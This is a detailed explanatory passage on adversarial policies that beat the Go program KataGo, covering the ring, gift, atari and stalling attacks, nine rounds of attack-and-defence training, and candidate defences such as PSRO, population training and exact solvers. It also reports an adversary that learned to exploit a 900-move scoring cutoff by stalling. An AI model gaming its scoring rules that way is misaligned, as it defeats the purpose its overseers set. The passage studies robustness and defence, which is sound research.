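The purely convolutional network in this study learned from human games and still lost 70 per cent of the games that started with a ring. Its ownership predictions were often wrong about the ring itself, so these losses were not just the result of weak play elsewhere. The study doesn't discuss what this implies about self-play, which may make the problem worse but apparently isn't necessary for a network to develop it.

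The human games and the self-play games probably both contain too few large rings in real danger. This fits the second half of Wu's explanation and the early effect of the ring positions that KataGo's training has included since December 2022. Only a small share of self-play games started from these positions, but within two months the network's predictions for many positions of this kind had changed dramatically.

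But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo networks that had trained on many rings still lost to new versions of the attack. The type of network also seems to matter, since the mixed and convolutional networks learned from the same human games but performed very differently on rings. The evidence is consistent with all these networks learning shortcuts from data with few rings, and with some designs generalising better than others from the examples they get.

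The KataGo project did not test a different architecture during the period these experiments cover. Its 18-block networks, introduced in 2023, rearranged the layers inside each block but were still convolutional, as were the larger 28-block networks that began to appear in May 2024.

A more informative experiment would be to train the mixed network by self-play on the full-size board and then train a new adversary against it. Wu and colleagues believe self-play could make their network lose even fewer games to the cyclic attack, but Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness to persist.

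## Does training on known attacks stop new ones?

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original cyclic adversary soon stopped beating it. Researchers then trained new adversaries against three later networks and beat all three, usually by capturing another ring. In a separate experiment with nine alternating rounds of defence and attack, a new adversary again beat the defended network.

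### Starting games with a ring on the board

In positional adversarial training, some self-play games start from a position taken from a known attack, and KataGo plays both sides from there. The ring of stones is already at risk of capture, so the attacking side has a fair chance of finding the capturing moves, and the value head trains on lost games that ordinary self-play almost never produces.

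KataGo's developers needed to start very few self-play games from ring positions. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share was 0.08 per cent at first, using hand-written positions, and grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged. By comparison, about 14 per cent of KataGo's self-play games start from rare positions, such as variations of the Flying Dagger opening.

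The totals on KataGo's training site work out at about 50 recorded positions per game. At that rate, KataGo played roughly 5 million games between the start of ring training and the May 2023 network. If the share of ring games stayed at 0.08 per cent, only about 4,000 of these games started from a ring.

That was enough to stop the original attack. Without search, the 2022 network had lost every test game to the cyclic adversary. The project's web page *Early adversarial training* reports that the May 2023 network, also without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games.

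Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network. After another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) against that network with 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 games against 100,000 visits, though with so few games the true rate could be from 7 to 33 per cent. The adversary still captured a ring but now built it in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

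One possible explanation was that KataGo had not yet trained on ring positions for long enough. To test this, Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network from the end of 2023, which had trained 3.3 times as much since those positions were introduced.

### The December 2023 network

The researchers trained two adversaries against this network. The first started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. They call it the continuous adversary because they kept replacing its victim with KataGo's latest release from August to December 2023. It won 65 per cent of games when the December network used 4,096 visits and 27 per cent when the network used 65,536.

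This adversary nearly always builds the same shape inside the ring, while the original adversary's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that ring training had removed many of the ways to attack KataGo, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

In a sample game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo used 65,536 visits. By move 98, it had loosely surrounded the adversary's central group with a ring of stones, and the adversary completed its usual inner shape at move 122. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 210, for example by connecting it to other stones, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring seven moves later.

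To find a different kind of attack, the researchers started the second adversary from an early checkpoint of the original cyclic run, which could beat the 2022 network without search but had not yet learned to use rings. They trained it for about 1,700 GPU-days against the December network, raising the victim's visits from 4 to 512.

Training games ended after 900 moves, and the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to exploit this by dragging games out with long ko fights, until 59 per cent of them reached the limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that were winning only if the game stopped there. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, which cut the share to 22 per cent, and then made the penalty worse than any normal loss, which cut it to zero.

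### The gift attack, move by move

The second adversary eventually learned the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and cannot recapture. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December network with 512 visits. Go players call the underlying pattern "sending two, returning one". In a simplified case, three points lie in a row, with black stones bordering points 1 and 2 and white stones bordering point 3.

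1. White has a stone on point 2. Points 1 and 3 are empty, and it is White's turn.
2. White adds a stone on point 1. The two white stones now have only one liberty, point 3.
3. Black plays on point 3 and captures both.
4. White wants to play on point 2 again, which would capture the black stone on point 3. But the board would then look exactly as it did at the start, so positional superko forbids the move.

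Under situational superko, White could recapture, but that would return the board to its earlier position, now with Black to move, so the gift at best wastes a turn.

It does much more damage when Black has a nearly dead group next to these points. If White cannot recapture at once, Black can use the captured space to make an eye. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the adversary plays Black and KataGo plays White with 512 visits:

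1. KataGo puts its winning chance at 98 per cent by move 24. For the first hundred moves or so, Black just seems to be playing badly.
2. At moves 117 and 127, Black plays into White's territory. With correct play, White will eventually capture these stones.
3. At move 206, KataGo offers two stones for the first time. This does no harm yet, and it repeats the offer several times, both there and on the left side.
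4. At move 263, Black makes an eye at the top. One more eye would save the whole group, so further gifts are now dangerous.
5. KataGo makes another gift at move 344. Black captures the two stones at move 345, superko prevents the recapture, and Black makes the second eye at move 347.
6. KataGo still appears to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left at move 366. Black goes on to win by 10.5 points.

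After a capture like the one at move 345, White's only way out is to make a threat elsewhere that Black must answer. The board will then have changed, so White can legally recapture. The attack therefore works best when White has few such threats.

KataGo trained with superko rules, but its network input marks only the moves these rules forbid in the position it is evaluating. When KataGo makes the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so it has to find the problem by searching. With more than about 1,024 visits it usually does, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply.

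Training on rings probably did not create this weakness. After the researchers reported it, David Wu found that older networks also misjudge positions from the adversary's games. The adversary won no games against the 2022 network, apparently because it had learned to set up these positions only against the network it trained on.

### A patch, then a bigger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 per cent to zero in 200 games, and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65 to 3 per cent. KataGo learned to resist this attack much faster than the original cyclic one, which had taken several hundred million training steps.

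Tseng and colleagues then attacked the May 2024 network. They again started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, and trained it for only 293 GPU-days. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. They stopped while its win rate was still rising because training against victims that search more had come to require too much compute.

This adversary builds a longer, larger ring than earlier adversaries did. In a sample game against KataGo with 65,536 visits, it had started a wide inner group by move 23 and began to surround KataGo's stones in earnest around move 129. KataGo closed the ring at move 198, the losing move in this game, and the adversary captured the ring at move 233.

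The big-ring attack also works against earlier networks. At 65,536 visits, it beat the December 2023 network in 35 per cent of games. The continuous adversary won 27 per cent, although it had trained against KataGo networks from that period for nearly four times as long. So the weakness existed before the February patch, but the first search for ring attacks had found a different, narrower one.

### Nine rounds of defence and attack

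KataGo's developers added new positions only when somebody found an attack, and they used few of them. Tseng and colleagues automated this process with iterated adversarial training and made adversarial games a much larger part of training. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

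During training, 18 per cent of the victim's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. In the games against the adversary, the victim learned only from its own moves, so these games supplied about 10 per cent of its training data. In preliminary tests, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go with 20 per cent or more adversarial data, and it learned the defence slowly with 5 per cent or less.

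Playing the adversary directly takes more games than starting from chosen positions, but it doesn't require someone who knows Go well enough to choose those positions. The games from earlier rounds stayed in the victim's training data, which probably helped it keep its earlier defences.

The table shows the computation for each round and the highest number of visits the victim used while the adversary trained.

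| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Highest victim visits in attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each defence worked against the adversary it was built for. With 256 visits, the victims quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against that adversary, and they kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But they rarely reached a 100 per cent win rate, even though their opponents played very bad Go, and with only 4 visits they remained easy to beat.

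All nine new adversaries won with rings that differed mainly in the group inside. The first kept a small living group there, and the second built a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed an area and let the victim invade it. The invading stones then cut off the inner group and formed the ring. The seventh and eighth adversaries put ko fights inside, and the ninth used a compact diamond of four stones.

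Tseng and colleagues say that a human who knows how to stop one version of the ring attack could almost certainly stop them all. The final victim had trained against nine ring adversaries, including the original, but still lost to the next one in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes one of the games with 65,536 visits, in which the adversary had its diamond in place by move 39. The victim closed a ring around the diamond by move 80. The adversary let the ring grow and slowly surrounded it, finishing at move 193. By then the victim could no longer save the ring, though the adversary didn't capture it until move 231.

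### Attacks from outside the nine rounds

The ninth adversary was developed directly from the adversaries the victim had trained against. A real attacker would probably not have those earlier versions, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries that had never played the victims from earlier rounds.

One adversary started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. Its method is called the atari attack because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for a stone or group with one liberty left. It also gets the victim to link parts of its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner plays on the other and stays connected, so players normally consider the shape very strong.

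In a sample game, the victim made its first bamboo joint at move 24 and had a large ring by move 102. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding it. At move 217, the adversary threatened to split the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, each time filling one of the ring's liberties. It filled another at move 222, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have escaped by capturing one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

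The atari adversary won 81 per cent of games when the victim used 512 visits, a superhuman setting, but 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues call the second new adversary the stalling adversary because it passes on its first few turns. It started from the finished cyclic adversary, and it won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. When it passes as Black, the victim could win at once by passing too, because of the komi, but a standard KataGo setting prevents this. Switching that setting off defeats the adversary when it plays Black. The researchers expect that training without the setting would have produced a different ring attack.

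It isn't clear whether either adversary could have learned to beat a deeper search. Both had stopped improving when training ended, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary shows that the final victim still has weaknesses at high visit counts, even though these two adversaries did not find them.

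The checkpoint an adversary starts from seems to matter a great deal. The gift and atari adversaries both started from the early checkpoint without rings, and neither works well against deep search. The continuous, big-ring and ninth-round adversaries started from later checkpoints that could already beat a deep search, and all three can beat one too. The stalling adversary is an exception, because it also started from a later checkpoint but does not work well against deep search. In another test, an adversary started from the 2022 KataGo network and trained against that same network, and its win rate did not change in 50 million steps.

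### The results side by side

The next table gives each adversary's win rate at the visit counts tested. The second-to-last column shows the adversary's total training compute as a share of the victim's, including the compute used to train the adversaries it started from. The last column shows the GPU-days of training added for this victim.

| Victim | Opponent | Victim's visits | Opponent's win rate | Share of victim's compute | GPU-days added |
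|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 1,155 |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% | same run |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | about 1,700 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | same run |
| May 2024 | Big ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | 293 |
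| May 2024 | Big ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | same run |
| Final nine-round victim | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% | 1,005 |
| Final nine-round victim | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | same run |
| Final nine-round victim | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% | 1,237 |
| Final nine-round victim | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% | same run |
| Final nine-round victim | Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% | 211 |
| Final nine-round victim | Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% | same run |
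| Final nine-round victim | 2022 network | 4,096 | 66% | 77% | none |

In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report win rates of 92 per cent for a ring attack on a KataGo network with positional training and 90 per cent for the ninth adversary, but they do not give the number of visits. Their results at 4,096 visits are 65 and 59 per cent, so the higher figures must come from victims that searched less. Those victims probably used a few hundred visits, because the adversaries had to win 90 per cent of their training games at that level before moving on to harder victims. The introduction also lists the compute used for the first attack as 8 per cent of the defence's, while the detailed results give 13 per cent.

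The final victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes the compute used to train the adversaries it faced in training. Without them, the total is about 22,000 GPU-days, and the ninth adversary's compute as a share of that total rises from 26 to 33 per cent.

### Did the defence weaken ordinary play?

The last row of the table shows ordinary Go rather than an attack, where the undefended 2022 network plays somewhat better than the final victim. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the nine rounds lowered the network's rating by 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits.

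The final victim is still far stronger than any human, with an estimated rating of 5017 against a human record of 3877. In this range, doubling KataGo's search adds roughly 150 points in ordinary play, so the victim could recover its lost strength by searching less than twice as long. The extra search is a small drawback if the defence works, but it is harder to justify if a new adversary can still win 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

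The adversarial games may not have caused all of the loss of strength. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers also trained the victims under only one set of rules and switched off several features of KataGo's self-play, including handicap games and varied komi. A run with these changes but no adversary would show how much of the loss they caused. The preliminary tests suggest that the adversarial games caused some of it, since the network weakened more when they made up a larger share of its training.

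KataGo's own ring training did not obviously weaken its play. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks both needed fewer visits than the 2022 network to reach superhuman strength. But KataGo's design and training had also improved in the meantime, which could hide a small loss of strength.

### Why the attacks cost more than the defences

Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The victim was already excellent at Go and only had to learn to answer one fixed opponent. The adversary had to find a new way to win, first against a victim that barely searched and then against stronger ones, and each training game took longer as the victim's search visits increased.

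The ratio depends on what is counted. It is about 15 without the ninth adversary, which no victim trained against. Tseng and colleagues also think they wasted around 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by making the adversary practise against an unfinished version of the victim, and leaving those out too lowers the ratio to 13. The ratio would be higher if it included all 703 GPU-days used to train the first adversary, which took that long because of a poor setting. The researchers counted only 238, their estimate of what it should have taken.

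If someone else finds the attacks, the defender needs less compute than the attacker. An attacker may spend hundreds of GPU-days on a new adversary, which the defender can then neutralise in about 30 GPU-days. But the defender can do this only after the attack is known, and perhaps after it has done damage. A defender who wants to be safe beforehand also has to spend compute searching for attacks.

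In *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work, the researchers say that the defences did at least make new attacks require more compute. Results against the December 2023 network support this. The original adversary reached a win rate of about 65 per cent against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training. The continuous adversary reached the same rate against the December 2023 network after 4,476 GPU-days, counting all training since the original run began.

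An attacker who already has an older adversary needs much less compute. Starting from the May 2023 adversary, it took another 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network in 75 per cent of games, which is less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train that network. From the same starting point, the newest of the KataGo networks also took the least compute to beat at 4,096 visits.

### Would much more of this training work?

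Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may defend it fully. Their nine rounds were a limited test of this idea, because the researchers stopped when they ran out of computation. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries also did badly once their victims used 16 visits or more, so training against them may have done little to strengthen the next victims.

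What the victims learned also seems to carry over to new attacks. None of them had trained against the continuous adversary, but the first four did progressively better against it before the improvement stopped. Attacks also became harder to train for a while. The first two adversaries progressed to training against victims using 1,024 visits after 238 and 439 GPU-days, while the fifth got no further than 32 visits in 862 GPU-days. If each round makes the next attack somewhat harder to find, enough rounds might make new attacks too hard to find.

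The ninth round showed that the victims from the middle rounds had not become much more secure. Its adversary had more training and better settings, with the victims' visits gradually raised to 512. It could then beat every victim in the series, even when they used 4,096 visits. The adversaries in the middle rounds had probably got stuck improving a mediocre attack.

Longer training on ring positions didn't fully protect KataGo's main run either. By May 2024, it had trained on them for about a year and a half, with new ones added twice, but it still lost to a slightly larger ring. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the idea to a ring of any size, but the networks seem to learn about particular rings and their surroundings. Training may therefore have to cover every variation that an adversary can find.

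Nobody knows how many attacks there are. If a hundred more rounds used as much compute on average as the first nine, they would take about 60,000 GPU-days, nearly all of it for finding attacks. That is around 1.4 times the compute used to train the May 2024 network. A well-funded developer could afford it, but a volunteer project would struggle, and the results so far give no reason to expect that a hundred more rounds would be enough to stop new attacks.

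Tseng and colleagues suggest making this training more effective either by reducing the compute needed to find attacks, so that the victim can train on many more, or by getting the network to learn more from each attack. The second approach would address the failure in these experiments more directly, because the victim trained on nine versions of the same trick and still did not recognise a tenth.

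### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. They left out the larger 28-block networks because their attack software could not run them without an update.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. In March 2026, its developers published a 28-block network that a contributor had trained with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. In April they added a much larger 40-block network and started using it to generate self-play games. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo had also released networks based on transformers by August. The company says the new design makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it gives no results against adversaries.

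The latest networks in KataGo's main run have trained on about 5.9 billion recorded positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If the developers kept including the ring positions, the newer networks have had more than twice as much training on them as the May 2024 network. The 2025 and 2026 updates on KataGo's site cover network sizes, search and software, but not adversarial training.

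KataGo's official ratings don't measure resistance to attacks. They come from about two million games between KataGo networks, and the developers warn that playing only each other may inflate the ratings slightly. To find out whether the 2026 networks are safer, researchers would have to train a new adversary against them and test it at high visits.

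## Which other defences could work?

Researchers have proposed several defences that don't depend on someone finding each attack first. Some change how the program trains, and others protect it while it plays. Tseng and colleagues suggested most of them as future work on Go, without testing them.

| Defence | Where researchers have tested it | Status in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a population of opponents | StarCraft, poker and small games | Proposal |
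| Learning rules that aim at an equilibrium | Poker, Stratego and small games | Proposal |
| Starting self-play from unusual positions | KataGo | In use, but new attacks still win |
| Automatic search for positions the program misjudges | Other multi-agent games | Proposal as a defence |
| Latent or relaxed adversarial training | Other kinds of neural network | Proposal |
| Detecting or limiting an attacker's queries | Image classifiers | Proposal |
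| Updating the victim while the attacker trains | KataGo, through occasional patches | Continuous updates are a proposal |
| Exact solvers for local fights | Life-and-death problems | Proposal as a safeguard |

### Adding one best response at a time

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The method builds a collection of policies and trains each new one against a mixture of the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors shows how it works:

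1. Start with a single policy that always plays rock.
2. The best response is paper, so add it. In the smaller game that allows only rock and paper, paper never loses, so the equilibrium is to play paper every time.
3. The best response to paper is scissors, so add that too. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time.
4. No strategy gains anything against this mixture, so stop.

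In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability does not fall gradually, because a player who always plays paper is as exploitable as one who always plays rock, and only mixing all three moves equally is safe. Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle, the older method behind PSRO, may have to go through every strategy in a game before it finishes, but they also cite evidence that in many games the final mixture needs far fewer.

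In a larger game, PSRO plays its policies against each other, records the average results in a table and uses the table to calculate a mixture of the policies. It then uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to that mixture. In Leduc poker, where Lanctot and colleagues could measure exploitability exactly, PSRO improved quickly and then levelled off. Another method, based on fictitious play, started more slowly but ended up less exploitable.

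PSRO might discover the cyclic attack and train the agent until the attack no longer works, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. Their nine rounds of attack and defence already resemble PSRO. They also measured how every adversary did against every victim, but used the results only for evaluation. PSRO would use them to set how often the next victim faces each adversary.

The main obstacle to PSRO is the compute it needs. Each best response to a Go program amounts to a new attack, and the nine attacks took an average of 568 V100 GPU-days each. PSRO may also suit Go badly because it usually produces a mixture of policies, from which the program draws one at the start of each game. If every network in the mixture misjudges some kind of ring, an adversary that knows all the variants can still win. Perfect play in Go doesn't require randomness, because neither player has hidden information, so a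 developer would want a single network without these weaknesses.

### Leagues and populations

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents with different objectives. Some of these agents, called exploiters, tried only to find weaknesses in the others, and the main agents had to learn to beat them. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes the league as inspired by PSRO. AlphaStar beat top human players, but KataGo does too, so those wins don't show how AlphaStar would do against a new adversary trained against the finished agent.

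Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran that test on much simpler agents that don't use tree search. They alternated between training a population of opponents to beat the current main agent and training the main agent to beat all of them. The opponents differed only in their random initial weights. The researchers then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it.

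One of their games was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. The researchers then trained agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally made the agent harder to beat, and attackers needed almost twice as many training steps to beat an agent trained with 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play.

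This protection required a lot of extra training. Every opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so a population of 80 multiplied the defender's training by 81, while the attacker's training slightly less than doubled. Adversaries that kept training also eventually overtook the population-trained agents. Against the self-play agents, by contrast, the average adversary got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play agents was unstable, so self-play may not be safer against an attacker who trains for longer.

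In the researchers' second game, Simple Push, only one player knows which of two landmarks is the target. The original attack failed until the researchers added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless symbols. Training the victim against two opponents then protected it as well as training it against 16. Adversaries had to train for at least as long as the victim to outperform its training opponents, and even twice as much training did not help them much.

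Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed in training may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions. If so, a Go agent might need only a few opponents, because almost all the strong attacks found so far capture a ring of stones. But Tseng and colleagues' victim networks learned to stop nine ring attacks and still lost to the next, so they apparently treat small variations as separate strategies.

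Training 20 adversaries, each with as much compute as the original cyclic adversary, would take about 44,000 GPU-days, far more than it took to train the 2022 KataGo network. Adversaries trained from existing ones need less compute but are more likely to find the same kind of attack.

### Methods that aim at an equilibrium

Instead of collecting opponents, a program can use a learning rule that leads towards a Nash equilibrium. The best-known example is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which poker programs have used to beat professionals. A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned by choosing it in the past.

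Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock and loses to paper, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so their regrets are 1 and 2. Under a simple rule, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, so in the next round she plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If both players keep using this rule, their average play over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. CFR applies the rule separately to every situation a player can distinguish, which in poker means each combination of her own cards and the betting so far.

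The guarantee covers two-player zero-sum games, but the method stores a table of numbers for every situation in the game. Perolat and colleagues put the largest games handled this way at about 10^14 situations, even with compression, and Go has vastly more. Neural networks can replace the table, but then the program only approximates the method the proof covers.

DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues built for the board game Stratego, takes another route. Stratego players hide the identities of their pieces, and its game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. DeepNash learns by self-play without search, using a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD). Ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it, so R-NaD changes the rewards to stop the circling. A player's adjusted reward is

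r − η log(π(a) / ρ(a)) + η log(π′(b) / ρ′(b))

Here r is the game's own reward, π(a) is the probability that the player chose her action a, and ρ(a) is the probability that a fixed reference policy gives it. The last term makes the same comparison for the opponent's action b. The constant η sets the strength of the adjustment, which penalises a player for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does.

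1. Choose a reference policy for each player.
2. Let both players learn with the adjusted rewards until their policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new references and repeat.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player should show heads half the time. Perolat and colleagues start both players' references at 99.9 per cent heads, with η = 0.2. After the first round, one player shows heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the other 26.3 per cent. Further rounds bring both closer to one half.

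R-NaD provably reaches the equilibrium in small games of this kind. The proof doesn't directly apply to DeepNash, which uses neural-network estimates instead of exact calculations. A perfectly unexploitable Stratego player would win at least half its games against anyone (DeepMind, 2022). To check how close DeepNash comes, researchers would need to find the best response to it, which Perolat and colleagues call computationally intractable to estimate during training.

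The evidence for DeepNash comes from ordinary opponents. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight other programs. KataGo would pass similar tests despite its vulnerability to adversarial attacks. DeepNash also needed extra processing at play time to filter out unlikely moves and clear mistakes, and a former world champion helped find weaknesses in successive versions.

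A newer Stratego agent adds search at play time. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, report that it reached a "vastly superhuman" level with training that cost a few thousand dollars. This makes strong play in such games much cheaper, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do against the opponent best able to beat it.

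### What happens when researchers measure exploitability

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that calculate exact best responses in five smaller games with hidden information, including a version of Liar's Dice and variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish.

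One study compared seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. Four came from game theory: PSRO, R-NaD, a method based on fictitious play and one based on CFR. The other three were general-purpose reinforcement learning methods trained by self-play, with settings that encouraged more random play than usual.

None of the four game-theoretic methods did better than the simpler, general-purpose ones. PSRO did badly in most games, although in one it sometimes found an exact equilibrium. It won only about a quarter of its Liar's Dice games against each of the simpler methods. R-NaD and the fictitious-play method occasionally came close to the simpler methods but were usually more exploitable.

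Each run lasted only 10 million steps, and longer training might change the ranking. The researchers also tested the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of successors. Still, a proof that a method converges with exact calculations doesn't ensure low exploitability after a realistic amount of training with neural networks.

R-NaD may also address the wrong problem for Go, because a rule that stops training from cycling won't teach a network about positions it rarely sees, such as endangered rings. PSRO is more promising here because it searches for a winning strategy, but that search is also the part that takes the most compute.

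### Finding weak positions automatically

KataGo's developers already start many self-play games from unusual positions, but people had to supply the ring positions. An automatic method could find far more. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that a trained agent handles badly, without training an adversary or using gradients. It keeps a varied collection of situations and favours those that expose larger mistakes, an approach called quality-diversity search. Generating attacks this way could take much less compute than the method used against KataGo, which needs a new training run for each adversary.

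In Go, such a search would need a reliable way to recognise mistakes. Lan and colleagues used a KataGo network with more search to check for them, but that network may also misjudge rings, even with a very deep search. Such a search could also produce many positions that no opponent can bring about. Training on those may waste computation, though it might still teach the network something general about rings.

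Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, found that simple modifications to AlphaZero considerably improved its performance when the environment changed after training, even with little search. But a Go adversary wins without changing the rules, so these modifications may not defend against one.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two other ways to generate attacks with less computation. In latent adversarial training, the developer perturbs the network's internal activations instead of searching for an input that causes a failure, and trains the network to give good answers anyway. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a kind of situation in which the program would fail, without constructing a concrete example.

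A Go developer might, for instance, disturb the few internal channels that Wang and colleagues linked to the error on rings, but it would be hard to decide what the network should then output. A small disturbance to an image classifier usually leaves the correct label unchanged, whereas in Go a single stone can decide whether a group lives. If the disturbed values correspond to a position in which the ring really is safe, training the network to rate the ring as endangered would make the network worse.

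### Watching for attackers

In a stateful defence, which Tseng and colleagues mention as an option, an operator who runs a program on a server records what each user does to recognise an attack in progress. Attackers of image classifiers often send many slightly different versions of one picture to see how the output changes, so a server can look for near-duplicates. A Go adversary's search also sends long series of similar positions, but so does an ordinary player who uses the program to analyse a game, and a detector might confuse the two.

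A simpler defence is to limit how many games each account can play. Czempin and Gleave argue that a defender may only need to make training slow enough to deter attackers with few resources. At a limit of 100 games a day, an attacker with one account would need nearly 28 years to play the million or so games that the original cyclic adversary trained on, but with 100 accounts it would take only about 100 days.

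Neither measure would stop an attacker who first trains against a public program. Keeping the network secret would not stop them either, as the wins against FineArt showed. These measures would protect best against an attack that works on only one program, such as the gift attack.

### Updating the victim

All the main attacks on KataGo rely on the victim staying the same while the adversary trains. An operator could retrain the victim whenever it starts losing to suspicious play. Learning to stop a known attack takes far less computation than finding a new one, so an operator who noticed each attack early could keep up with attackers.

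KataGo's developers already add positions from new attacks to its training, but slowly. Doing this continuously would require recognising an attack from a few lost games and training on them within days. The system would also need protection against users who deliberately feed it misleading games, and someone would have to check each new network before it went into use.

An attacker can also develop an attack on a downloaded copy and use it before the next update. Small updates may not be enough either, since the weakness behind the big-ring attack remained after a patch aimed at other rings.

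### Proving that a group can live

A solver can prove whether a group is safe, which a search guided by a neural network can only estimate. KataGo's pass-alive defence already includes a small exact check of this kind, which stopped the pass attack completely. Protecting a ring would require a much more powerful solver, because the ring's survival depends on future moves.

Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, examine the current state of such programs. A life-and-death problem asks whether a player can save particular stones whatever the opponent does. The solver needs a winning answer to every possible attack, and on a full board most of the opponent's moves have nothing to do with the fight. It uses relevance zones to rule these moves out:

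1. Suppose White wants to save a group. The solver tries a Black move and finds a White reply that makes the group pass-alive.
2. It marks the points that this result depends on. They form the relevance zone, and stones elsewhere can't change the result.
3. Any other Black move outside the zone fails to the same White reply, so the solver can skip all of these moves at once.
4. It repeats this for the Black moves inside the zone and combines the resulting zones into one for the original position.

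The solver can also store each proven pattern in a table and reuse it whenever the same stones appear within a zone, whatever the rest of the board looks like.

Shih and colleagues tested the solver on 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun. An older method had solved 11. With relevance zones, the solver solved 68 within five minutes each, and adding the pattern table raised this to 83. It could search about 200,000 positions in five minutes on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, an old consumer graphics card. On the 83 problems, the table made the solver 4.74 times faster overall, and nearly 30 times faster on one of them.

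The remaining 23 problems were too hard to solve within the time limit. The solver also had trouble with rare patterns in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays back into the empty space to capture in return. In one such problem, its network rated a position at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black could win. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few examples, which is also a likely reason for KataGo's trouble with rings.

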